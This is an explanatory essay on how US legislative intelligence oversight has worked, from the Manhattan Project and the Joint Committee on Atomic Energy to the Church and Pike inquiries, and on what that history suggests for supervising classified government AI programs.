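# Legislative intelligence oversight as a model for supervising classified AI programs

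## Why secret programs are overseen by a few people on behalf of everyone else

Legislative intelligence oversight is the supervision of a state's secret agencies by members of its legislature. In the United States, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence do most of this work. Congress created them in 1976 and 1977, after press reports and two congressional inquiries exposed spying on Americans and secret meddling abroad. Their members meet behind closed doors, read classified papers, and approve programs they may not describe to their voters. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) have a similar role, reviewing surveillance in secret. The US government now also runs advanced artificial intelligence on its classified networks, and could one day have nearly exclusive access to such a system. Whether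 similar oversight could work for a secret AI program depends on how intelligence oversight operates and how well it has worked so far.

Governments do most of their work in view of people who can object. Voters can remove officials, reporters can request documents, and anyone an agency harms can sue it in open court. These checks depend on people outside the agency knowing what it did, which secrecy prevents. Voters cannot punish officials for a program they have never heard of. A reporter who obtains a secret file probably got it from someone who broke the law by handing it over. And a man whose phone the government secretly taps has no reason to sue, because he doesn't know about the tap.

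Publishing everything about secret programs would let the public oversee them directly, but it would also ruin some programs the public would want to keep. Democracies have mostly settled on delegated oversight instead, in which a small group cleared to see secret activity monitors it on behalf of a legislature and a public who may not see it themselves. For some US covert actions (secret operations meant to influence events abroad), this group may shrink to eight congressional leaders, known as the "Gang of Eight". *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018), a report by Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research Service, describes the purpose of oversight as finding out whether secret programs are "legal, ethical, and respectful of civil liberties".

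The public cannot easily check the delegates themselves. Suppose one senator asks hard questions in a closed briefing and another pays no attention. If both tell reporters afterward that they are satisfied, voters cannot tell which one asked the hard questions. The delegates also disagree about what their job is. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members see themselves mainly as helping the agencies perform better, some as a counterweight to the president, and some as a check on the agencies themselves. Because the public cannot watch the work, it cannot see which of these jobs its delegates are doing.

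### Classification, clearances and compartments

The president writes most of the secrecy rules. Congress has legislated on parts of the subject, but as the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* explains, executive orders usually determine who may classify information, at what level, who may see it and how it becomes public again. The executive branch therefore largely decides what its overseers may talk about.

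Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Officials who significantly doubt the need to classify something are supposed to leave it unclassified, but this instruction creates no rights that a court could enforce. A leak does not automatically declassify information, so a senator may still be barred from confirming a fact that newspapers have published.

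A clearance is the government's judgement that it can trust a person with secrets. Investigators look into the applicant's background, officials decide, and checks continue afterwards. Members of Congress get access by virtue of their office, but their staff must go through this process. Clearances are common. Roughly 5.5 million people were eligible for one in early fiscal 2026, up from 4.6 million in fiscal 2021, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs, which used an official progress report.

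So many people are eligible for Top Secret information that the classification alone doesn't keep a program very private. Agencies therefore put their most sensitive work in compartmented programs, which are open only to people named on an access list. A clearance alone is not enough. The list matters more for oversight than the classification does, because a staff member with the highest clearance and twenty years' experience may not know that a program exists if she is not on its list, and she can't ask about a program she doesn't know exists.

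### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways legislatures watch agencies, and political scientists still use the distinction. In police-patrol oversight, legislators examine a sample of what agencies do, on their own initiative, to look for violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules and procedures that let other people complain, then wait for complaints. The Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* lists these people as whistleblowers, interest groups and constituents.

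The 1984 paper was a reply to scholars who thought that Congress neglected oversight because policy had become too complex, because members wanted to keep the bureaucracy out of politics, or because Congress was too decentralised to build strong oversight bodies. McCubbins and Schwartz thought that these scholars had found few patrols and overlooked the alarms. Their argument starts from the premise that legislators want credit with their supporters and have little time to earn it. A patrol spends most of its time on agency conduct that turns out to be fine, which earns the member no credit. It also covers only a sample, so it can miss violations that hurt the member's own voters. An alarm takes little of the member's time, because the complainant finds the problem, and responding to it earns a constituent's gratitude. Alarms also help when laws are vague. If Congress has not said exactly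 what it wants, a patrol may not recognise a violation, but a complaint identifies a particular agency and a particular injury.

This theory is fairly reassuring for ordinary government. If the pension office underpays ten thousand people, some of them will write to their representatives, so legislators will hear about the problem even if no committee is auditing pension payments.

Secrecy disables most of the alarms that would alert legislators to harm. An alarm works only if someone notices the harm, knows which agency caused it, may lawfully report it, and can reach a legislator who may lawfully listen. The target of secret surveillance does not notice it, and interest groups cannot study secret rules. An employee inside the program knows what is happening but risks prosecution if she tells someone who isn't authorized to hear it, which may well include her own representative. Insiders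 can still go to the press or to an inspector general (a watchdog official inside the agency who reports to its head and to Congress), and outsiders can still sue for documents. Dividing a program into compartments shortens the access list, which reduces the number of insiders who could object.

A recent lawsuit over military AI gives some idea of how hard it is to raise an alarm under these conditions. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The news site The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, could not describe the terms until September 2026, fourteen months after the signing, and had to work from some 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. One document included a request for an OpenAI model with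 "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom refuse an instruction. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. As Biddle (2026) recounts in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then said some hours later to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI says that it rejected the clause and that the executed contract does not contain it, which may well be true. But a newsroom with lawyers still could not establish what the contract said, even though its existence was public knowledge.

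With most alarms gone, legislators who want to know about secret programs have to patrol, which the theory expects them to avoid. Secrecy further weakens their incentive, because a member who finds something usually cannot tell voters about it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) draws the same conclusion about closed-door questioning of officials who approve cyber weapons, calling it "unambiguously a patrol" and saying that the literature predicts legislators will do too little of it. That prediction comes from a theory about ordinary agencies, and members of the intelligence committees may have other motives, such as patriotism, curiosity or a taste for secrets. Their record since 1976 is the closest thing to a test of the prediction.

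### Four things an overseer needs

An effective overseer is kept informed, understands what it is told, is independent of the people it watches, and can act on what it learns.

The Congressional Research Service traces the Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 to Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) operations in Chile and Southeast Asia that Congress had not been told about. The amendment barred spending on covert action unless the president sent Congress a finding, a formal statement of why the operation mattered to national security.

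Overseers can also receive a lot of inaccurate information. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), it rechecked 305 statistics on the clearance process at seven agencies and found 191 of them, or 63 percent, inaccurate or incomplete. Much of what agencies had reported to Congress and the public from 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances take, largely because the wrong calculation method was used. Errors like these can occur without concealment, and the audit that found them took more than two years.

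The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 interviewed numerous members of Congress from both parties, along with their staff. In 2004 it listed members' "unfamiliarity with the subject" among the reasons for substantial change. It wanted to abolish term limits on the intelligence committees so that members could stay long enough to learn, and the Senate did so that year.

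Before the permanent intelligence committees existed, the CIA nominally answered to subcommittees of the Armed Services Committees, which many people thought were too close to the agency to judge it objectively.

A committee can know all about a program and still lack the power to change it. The same commission suggested giving the intelligence committees control of the money as well as the power to authorise programs. This would have reduced the authority of the Appropriations Committees, and in 2007 the Senate committees involved settled for an agreement to coordinate more closely. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers consider the overlap between committees a strength, because it lets more members of Congress know what the agencies are doing. However, it helps members learn about a program much more than it helps them stop one they already know about.

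### What a state-held AI program would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a state-held frontier AI program, a government owns such models or has exclusive control of them, and keeps their abilities or uses secret. This definition excludes ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, the military assistants covered in TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* (2026), because the Pentagon adopted them openly and ordinary overseers can at least find them. It also excludes early access to companies' models, which isn't control, even if the National Security Agency (NSA) gets as much access as it would like under the government's voluntary testing program (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

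Such a program could take several forms, which are at very different stages as of December 2026. In the mildest, the company that trained the model keeps it, but only the government may use it. This form already exists, at least for variants of commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, from June 2025, announced versions of Claude "built exclusively" for those customers, which only people working in classified environments may use. Anthropic sells other Claude models to everyone else, so the government has sole use only of these versions, and outsiders cannot check how much they differ from the public ones.

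The US government has also controlled access to a new model without owning any part of it. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI called the restriction temporary and said it should not become the default.

A government can go further and contract for a model that is itself secret, though here it is harder to separate what has happened from what is planned. The prototypes from the 2025 contracts became the basis for tools that now run across the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Biddle. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to deploy their models on such networks. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) attributes Anthropic's absence to a dispute over safety restrictions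 on military use. Running a public model on a secret network doesn't make the model secret, but training it on classified data would. In March 2026 The Decoder relayed a report that the Pentagon was discussing letting companies train military versions on classified data, which models had until then been able to read but not learn from. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the training would happen in a secure data centre. This was still a plan when those reports appeared. A model trained on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments would presumably be as secret as they are, and only people with clearances could examine it.

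Nationalising an AI laboratory remains a proposal, though people argued about it for much of 2026. The argument began early in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. In June President Trump said that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares to a public fund, and notes that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy, while on the right Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objected that stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.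 She reported that the stakes were still only under discussion on November 1.

Advocates of full public ownership give different reasons for it. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that if the companies fail financially, the government should turn them into open national laboratories under democratic control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes such proposals and describes them as part of a long line of calls for political control made whenever a major technology appears.

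Who owns the laboratory matters less for oversight than this debate suggests. The open laboratories that Schneier and Sanders have in mind would not need delegated oversight, because Congress, the press and rival scientists could examine them directly, but a private company with a compartmented contract would need it badly. Private ownership also looks more likely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in mid-2026, argues that the United States is not close to formal nationalisation, even though a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions the possibility. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that nobody could settle quickly. The article predicts something more like the defence industry, with "private ownership, public dependence, classified interfaces, security clearances", unless a sudden leap in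 capability or a crisis changes the politics. It also cites reports that the NSA was already using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency did not own the model or have exclusive access to it, but its work with the model was still secret.

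## 1943 to 1974: the atomic bomb, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the CIA's informal overseers

Congress first dealt with a large secret technology during the Second World War, when it paid for the atomic bomb without most of its members knowing. The Army's bomb program, the Manhattan Project, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. In its early years it used money that Congress had voted for other things. *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States* (Pry, 2010) traces this practice to the Uranium Committee, a small group of scientists who studied whether a bomb was possible. The Bureau of Standards, a government physics laboratory, paid for their work from its own budget without Congress knowing. Once the Army took over, most of the money came from two vague headings in the War Department's budget, "Engineer Service, Army" and "Expediting Production".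 By 1944 the project needed more than these funds could provide, and the department had to ask Congress for more.

### Paying for the bomb

Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few legislators about the atomic bomb project. In the House they were Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. In the Senate they were the two party leaders, Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the subcommittee on military appropriations, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Pry counts these seven. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who researched the episode, says there were seven or eight in the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The organisers tried to leave no written record. One senator got a phone call an hour before his meeting and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going.

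General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, described the House meeting in a 1962 account that Pry quotes. Stimson went through the spending so far, the money still needed and the building schedule. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, explained how the bomb fitted into the war plans, and the scientist Vannevar Bush explained the physics and what the weapon might do. The three leaders approved "without reservation". They agreed that Rayburn would learn in advance where the requests would appear in the spending bill. The three leaders would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee that they had discussed these items with Stimson and Marshall and that the items "should not be questioned". Everyone else would hear only the most general reasons.

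The plan worked. The 1944 military spending bill included $800 million for the bomb under "expediting production". Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who asked about it. The hearings covered matters such as the training of air cadets. Senator Millard Tydings recalled in 1947 that Marshall had once asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and requested that it not ask what the money was for, and that the committee had asked whether a billion would be enough.

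The Manhattan Project depended on these leaders, and Pry is right to reject the common belief that Congress played no part in it. But the leaders mostly helped to hide the project. They heard a full account of it once, approved it, and used their standing to stop their colleagues from asking questions. Bush defended this kind of arrangement in 1949, arguing that a small-town lawyer can judge military proposals wisely because politicians reach Congress by learning whom to trust. Members trusted their leaders, who trusted Stimson. Stimson may have deserved that trust, but trust of this sort gives a legislature no way to notice when an official is mistaken or lying.

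Members of Congress who had not been told about the atomic bomb project sometimes asked questions. Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war production, began an inquiry that threatened to expose the project, and Stimson persuaded him to drop it until after the war. Truman learned what the project was only when he became president after Franklin Roosevelt's death.

By February 1945 House members were getting restless too. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary Patterson (1945) told Stimson that he had just asked a House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move more money into "Expediting Production". He had told the members that the project was extremely secret, that the president had ordered it, that it was vital to winning the war, and that it had already cost $1.2 billion. They asked several other questions, which he declined to answer,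 and they raised no objection.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on another appropriations subcommittee, was harder to satisfy. He paid for his own trips to military sites to look for waste, but the Army would not let him into this one. He told Patterson that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project either. Afterwards he advised Stimson to show Engel a rough table of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would keep Engel quiet for a while. He also suggested letting the congressional leaders choose two discreet senators and two discreet representatives to see the main plants. Engel eventually visited Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee. Groves wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns that some of what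 Groves said should be treated with caution.

Engel and his colleagues knew there was something to ask about because the project was enormous. It employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting them. According to Patterson, constituents had told their representatives a good deal about it, and rumours spread of great waste and expensive housing. These reports acted as a kind of fire alarm, but they covered only what outsiders could see. A secret program that needed few workers and no new towns, such as an AI model running in an existing data centre, would set off fewer alarms. The project was also better hidden from Congress than from the Soviet Union, whose spies had penetrated it.

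### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 made the weapon public, and Congress then spent a year arguing over who should control the technology. The War Department drafted a bill that would have given control to a powerful new commission with close ties to the military. At a House hearing, Representative Charles Clason asked Groves whether the bill left Congress "out of the picture except as regards appropriations", and Groves said yes.

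The Senate instead set up its own special committee under Brien McMahon, a freshman senator, and spent November and December 1945 questioning the project's scientists. Pry is struck by how fast the members learned. By December, Senator Edwin Johnson had suggested to an admiral that atomic power could drive submarines and that sea-based atomic weapons might best protect American cities. By 1946, power had shifted so far toward Congress that Groves, under questioning, agreed he would obey Congress over the president on atomic matters.

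The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic technology under the Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian commissioners. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party.

The act required the commission to keep the joint committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The commission therefore had to report its work while it was under way, without waiting to be asked. Congress had never given the executive branch such an instruction before. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of the joint committee as a model for intelligence oversight, found that the committee used its right to be informed vigorously, demanding information in a way that "arguably has no equivalent today".

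Congress also gave the committee sole jurisdiction over "all bills, resolutions, and other matters" concerning civilian and military atomic energy. Joint committees normally study a subject and leave the legislation to others, but this one could send bills to the floor of both chambers. No other permanent joint committee in modern times has had that power. The committee also had access to restricted atomic data closed to other committees, and it guarded that access jealously. A member of the House who disagreed with the committee about a reactor or a weapon therefore had to argue without that data.

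The committee gained further powers in 1951. The Senate let three of the committee's members sit on its Appropriations Committee when atomic spending came up, although the House appropriators never did the same. According to Power Magazine's *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 3*, a chapter from a hostile history of American nuclear power, Congress that year also let the committee review and nullify actions proposed by the commission, the White House or the military. This power was unusual, because committees that object to a proposed action usually have to complain or wait for the next budget.

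Members of the Joint Committee gained expertise through long service, since many held safe seats and stayed for decades. The committee could also pay its staff more than other committees were allowed to. Few congressional employees probably knew the agency they oversaw as well as James Ramey, the committee's executive director from 1956, who had been a lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission and had worked on the contract for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*.

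### Watchdog and promoter

Most people who have studied the joint committee consider it one of the strongest in the history of Congress, and the scholars Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who examined it closely in 1961, thought it might be the most powerful of all. In 1962, one observer credited it with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with rescuing the *Nautilus* from admirals who opposed it, and with almost everything that had happened in civilian atomic power. The committee was also mostly bipartisan, and a later Congressional Research Service study lists its good record of keeping secrets among the reasons people still propose copying it.

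Critics question how the committee used this influence. According to Power Magazine, its members were all enthusiasts for nuclear energy, and when they were angry with the commission, it was usually for moving too slowly. They made sure that atomic spending reached their own states and districts. When a president tried to cut or redirect a failing program, the commission turned to the committee for protection and generally got it. Staff moved back and forth between the two bodies. Ramey left the committee to become a commissioner, and a 1974 newspaper article called him the most influential of the previous decade. Chet Holifield, who chaired the committee several times, became a lobbyist for General Electric after he left Congress.

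The chapter is a polemic, but some of its evidence comes from inside the committee. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member and former commission lawyer, complained on the House floor in 1960 that the two bodies had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of who decided what. The Congressional Research Service's much more sympathetic 2004 study also refers to the committee's "unswerving dedication to the development of nuclear power".

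Both judgements seem largely right. On the four tests, the committee was better informed than any other overseer of secret work in its time, it understood what it heard, and it could act. Its weakness was independence. It stood up to presidents, generals and the commission itself, but it shared the commission's main goal. An overseer that shares an agency's goal will notice delay and timidity but is much less likely to notice haste. This was a serious defect because the committee also oversaw the commission's licensing of reactors.

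Much of this came from devoting a committee to a single technology. Members had reason to master the subject because they handled nothing else on the committee, and the commission could not play one committee off against another. But the committee's importance depended on that of atomic energy, which gave its members a stake in the technology's growth. A rival committee with other interests might ordinarily have corrected them, but none had the data to do so. Sole jurisdiction and exclusive access strengthened the committee against the executive branch and also protected it from the rest of Congress.

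Another committee with the same legal powers might not become as strong. The Congressional Research Service found that Congress had not intended to create such a dominant body, and that the committee became one through "personalities and circumstances". Hosmer had earlier made a similar complaint, asking for the law to settle matters that had been left to personalities and customs.

### How the joint committee ended

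The joint committee declined in the 1970s for several reasons. Nuclear power had delivered less than its promoters had promised, and public opinion turned against it. In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency around which the joint committee had been built, and separated the officials who licensed reactors from those who developed them. Nuclear power also now overlapped with the work of other committees, which wanted a share of the authority over it, and the House soon gave its Interior Committee authority over the civilian side. The Senate was trying to reduce the number of committees each member sat on, and six of the joint committee's eighteen seats were empty. In 1976 the reform group Common Cause published a report calling the joint committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

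The Congressional Research Service includes the committee's closeness to the commission among these causes, but leaves open whether the committee's great power helped bring it down. Which cause mattered most is hard to say. Even with many enemies in Congress, the committee might have survived if nuclear technology had been popular or if it had still had an agency to run. Congress abolished it by a law approved on September 20, 1977, and divided its functions among other committees (U.S. Congress, 1977).

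The duty to inform Congress remained after the joint committee ended. The US Code's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* subchapter obliges the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep whichever committees have jurisdiction "fully and currently informed". If a record falls under more than one committee's jurisdiction, each may have a copy. This ended the monopoly on atomic information within Congress, but it also meant no single committee had to know the whole subject. Congress later used the phrase "fully and currently informed" for the intelligence agencies as well.

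### The CIA's informal overseers

Congress created the CIA in 1947, a year after the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but did not secure a comparable right to know what the agency did. Representative Edward Devitt proposed a joint committee on intelligence in April 1948, and other members repeated the proposal for decades. Instead, the Armed Services subcommittees and a few senior appropriators who handled the budget oversaw the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves.

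Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican who was one of these overseers, said in a Senate debate in April 1956 that CIA officials met the Armed Services members at least twice a year and the Appropriations members at least once. Legislators, rather than the officials, were reluctant to discuss some subjects, he said, because there were things that he, as a member of Congress and a citizen, would rather not know. The Senate then voted 59 to 27 against a joint committee on the CIA.

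The chairmen probably could have learned much more than they did. They could not learn much about a worldwide agency in two or three meetings a year, and their reputed closeness to it cast doubt on their independence. They controlled the money the CIA needed every year, but that power was of little use against operations they did not know about. Some members later described the committees' attitude as "benign neglect". Senator Frank Church, who led the Senate inquiry that followed the press exposures of 1974, was harsher, and called the agencies' "immunity from congressional oversight" a basic reason for their misdeeds.

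Some legislators worked in both systems. Richard Russell of Georgia served regularly on the joint committee, and for most of the 1950s and 1960s he also chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he was the CIA's chief overseer and opposed the 1956 proposal. So the difference between the systems can't be explained only by the character of the overseers. The law required atomic officials to report information without being asked and gave the joint committee a staff who could understand it, while the CIA's overseers had to seek information out.

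Members of the joint committee also had more to gain from oversight than the CIA's overseers did. Atomic energy was only partly secret, so a member could point to a laboratory or a reactor in his state and take credit for the jobs, while a senator who learned about CIA operations in Chile would have had nothing to show voters at home. The committee's constant patrols therefore only seem to contradict McCubbins and Schwartz's theory that patrols earn legislators too little credit.

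## 1975 and 1976: what the Church Committee found and how it found it

Between 1970 and 1974, the press exposed most of the abuses that ended legislators' informal oversight of the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The legislators responsible for that oversight did not uncover the abuses themselves. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed in a magazine article that the Army was spying on civilian protesters. Two congressional committees scheduled hearings, and the Army started cutting back the program.

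On March 8, 1971, a group calling itself the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into the bureau's office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole files, and passed them to news outlets. The files exposed COINTELPRO, a secret program to disrupt political groups, and the FBI closed it seven weeks after the break-in. The Justice Department did not investigate COINTELPRO until 1974. That July and August, House Judiciary Committee chairman Peter Rodino asked the attorney general to brief the responsible subcommittee on the results, but got no response.

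In 1973 the CIA made a list of its own misdeeds. That May its director, James Schlesinger, learned that CIA officers had been in contact with the White House unit behind the Watergate break-in. He ordered employees to report anything that might violate the agency's charter. They sent in nearly 700 pages, which a staff member nicknamed the "Family Jewels". Robarge (2024), the CIA's chief historian, calculates in *Evolution of Surveillance Policies* that about 30 percent of the pages are duplicates, blank pages, news clippings and the like. Schlesinger's successor, William Colby, told the agency's overseers in Congress about the list, but the public heard nothing until December 22, 1974, when Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had run a "massive, illegal" operation against American dissidents. Nobody has established who Hersh's source was.

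These disclosures worked as fire alarms, but one depended on a burglary and another on a leak, rather than on channels that legislators had set up for complaints.

President Ford appointed a commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller in January 1975, partly hoping to head off a congressional inquiry. The commission reported in June that some CIA operations were "plainly unlawful", but many people thought it had gone easy on the agency. The Senate had already set up its own investigation on January 27, by a vote of 82 to 4.

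### How the Senate inquiry worked

The Senate asked its new committee to find out whether any federal agency had engaged in "illegal, improper, or unethical" intelligence activities. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*, party leaders chose its eleven members to represent a variety of political views. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat who had lobbied hard for the job, became chairman, and John Tower, a Texas Republican, became vice chairman. The committee had a year, which the Senate later extended to sixteen months, and a staff that reached 150.

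The senators decided they would learn more from studying tens of programs in depth than hundreds superficially. They took cases from every administration since Franklin Roosevelt's, which made it harder to dismiss the inquiry as an attack on one party. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the volume of its final report on domestic spying, reports that the committee examined some 800 witnesses, about 250 of them under oath behind closed doors and 50 in public. The committee also obtained about 110,000 pages of documents and held 126 full meetings.

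The committee had to bargain for those documents. Ford promised Church and Tower that the White House would cooperate, but in May 1975 his advisers drafted a plan for Colby to brief the committee without testifying and to avoid the details of particular covert actions. The committee could compel his testimony, and he testified. Papers often arrived late, partly because a rule let every agency mentioned in a document review it first. Even so, the senators judged cooperation "generally good".

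The committee made concessions too. It held most of its hearings in private. It wrote seven case studies of covert action and, at the CIA's request, published only the one on Chile. But it published its findings on assassination plots and on the NSA's collection of telegrams despite objections from the Ford administration.

Church and his colleagues thought the most important lesson of their work was that overseers need an agency's working papers. "Top level briefings do not adequately describe the realities," they wrote. For example, investigators in the Justice Department's 1974 inquiry agreed to read the FBI's summaries of COINTELPRO documents instead of the documents themselves. One summary described an anonymous letter to the leader of a Chicago gang, the Blackstone Rangers, that would "drive a wedge" between the gang and the Black Panthers. In the original memorandum, an FBI office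 noted that the gang was prone to shooting, proposed telling its leader that the Panthers had "a hit out for you", and observed that this might lead to reprisals. Someone who read only the summary would not have known that the letter was an attempt to provoke violence.

The FBI put almost everything in writing, which helped the investigators. But the CIA had destroyed its files on MKULTRA, a program that included giving drugs to people without their knowledge, in early 1973. Two years later it could find no definitive record of when the testing had stopped. Investigators of a secret AI program would presumably face the same problem, because they could reconstruct what officials had asked a model to do only if someone had kept the logs.

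### The House inquiry and its suppressed report

The House had much more trouble. In February 1975 it gave its investigation to Lucien Nedzi, who already chaired the Armed Services subcommittee that oversaw the CIA. In June the New York Times revealed that Colby had briefed Nedzi on the Family Jewels in 1973. Nedzi's fellow Democrats revolted and he resigned. The House rejected his resignation, but he refused to go on. In July the House started again with a new committee under Otis Pike of New York, which had until the end of January 1976 to finish.

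While Church concentrated on illegal acts, Pike asked what intelligence cost, whether it worked and who controlled it. *The Pike Committee Investigations and the CIA* (Haines, 1998) describes a letter in which Pike told Colby that he had looked for the CIA in the index of the federal budget, which went straight from the Center for Disease Control to the Chamizal Settlement. The head of the GAO, Congress's auditor, testified that he had no idea how much the CIA spent. Pike's committee concluded that the real budget for foreign intelligence was three or four times the figure given to Congress. If that is right, the appropriators of the 1950s and 1960s did not fully control even spending, which was supposed to be their strongest power.

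Pike refused to let the executive branch dictate how his committee could see secrets, and he claimed the right to declassify documents without the branch's consent. His staff once asked for "any and all documents" on a series of covert operations, "today, if possible". Each side accused the other of bad faith. The History News Network's *The Pike Committee and White House clashed over CIA secrets* describes the dispute as close to a constitutional showdown. House members who worried about the effect on the CIA blocked publication of the report. The Village Voice printed leaked portions in 1976, and a British publisher later published the full draft.

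Haines wrote for the CIA's own journal and puts much of the blame on Pike and his young staff. But he finds Pike's recommendations on the budget, such as disclosing the total and letting the GAO audit the agencies, far from "wild and crazy". Pike's chief of staff later said that the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House had caused him far more trouble than the CIA had. Pike arguably had the better case on principle, since a legislature that sees only what the executive chooses to show it is not much of a check. Church accepted limits that Pike would not, and he got a published report. He also had a bipartisan committee and more than twice as much time, so his willingness to bargain may not explain all the difference in outcome.

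### What the agencies had done, and who in Congress knew

The FBI ran COINTELPRO from 1956 to 1971, first to disrupt the Communist Party and later also the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan, black nationalist groups and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informers, which put them at risk of attack. From late 1963 until Martin Luther King's death in 1968, the bureau also tried to destroy him as a civil rights leader. It hid microphones in his hotel rooms and mailed him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself.

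Some members of Congress had known about COINTELPRO for years. In 1958 J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, told a House Appropriations subcommittee that the bureau had an "intensive program" to disrupt the Communist Party. In 1962 he explained that the FBI got halls to cancel the party's bookings at the last minute, packed its meetings with anticommunists and gave friendly reporters embarrassing questions to ask. In 1966 he added that the program now covered the Klan. An FBI official who attended several of these briefings said the members made "no critical comment". The Church Committee concluded that Hoover had apparently told the subcommittee more about COINTELPRO than he told the Justice Department or the White House.

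The subcommittee controlled the FBI's budget and knew part of what the FBI was doing, but it never asked for the details. One reason was sympathy with the FBI. The subcommittee's chairman, John Rooney, said on television in 1971 that the FBI had given him information about King from wiretaps or other sources. Asked whether that was proper, he replied, "Why not?" Another reason was fear. Many members of Congress believed, correctly, that the FBI held damaging information about politicians. In 1971 the House majority leader, Hale Boggs, warned that "the fear of surveillance" could compromise the freedom of people in public life as effectively as surveillance itself. An agency that can spy on its overseers threatens their independence in a way the Atomic Energy Commission could not.

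The CIA opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973, mostly mail between the United States and the Soviet Union that passed through New York. It built an index of almost 1.5 million names from them. The FBI opened at least 130,000 more letters between 1940 and 1966. CIA officials knew that opening the mail was illegal, but they worried about the "flap potential" if it came out. In 1970 the heads of both agencies told President Nixon in a signed document that mail opening had stopped, although the CIA's program continued.

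Congress seems not to have known about the mail program, though it came close to finding out. In 1965 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Long was investigating electronic surveillance and other intrusive methods, and the CIA considered suspending the program until the investigation ended. The chief postal inspector thought that the inquiry would "soon cool off", so the CIA carried on. According to an FBI memorandum, Long promised not to embarrass the bureau and agreed not to call its witnesses, but his inquiry still made the agencies nervous. In January 1966 Hoover rejected a proposal to bug King's hotel room on the same day that his deputy met one of Long's aides to try to prevent hearings. The Church Committee thought that a Justice Department legal brief might also explain Hoover's decision. Still, this suggests that police-patrol oversight can restrain an agency without finding anything,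 as long as the agency thinks it might find something.

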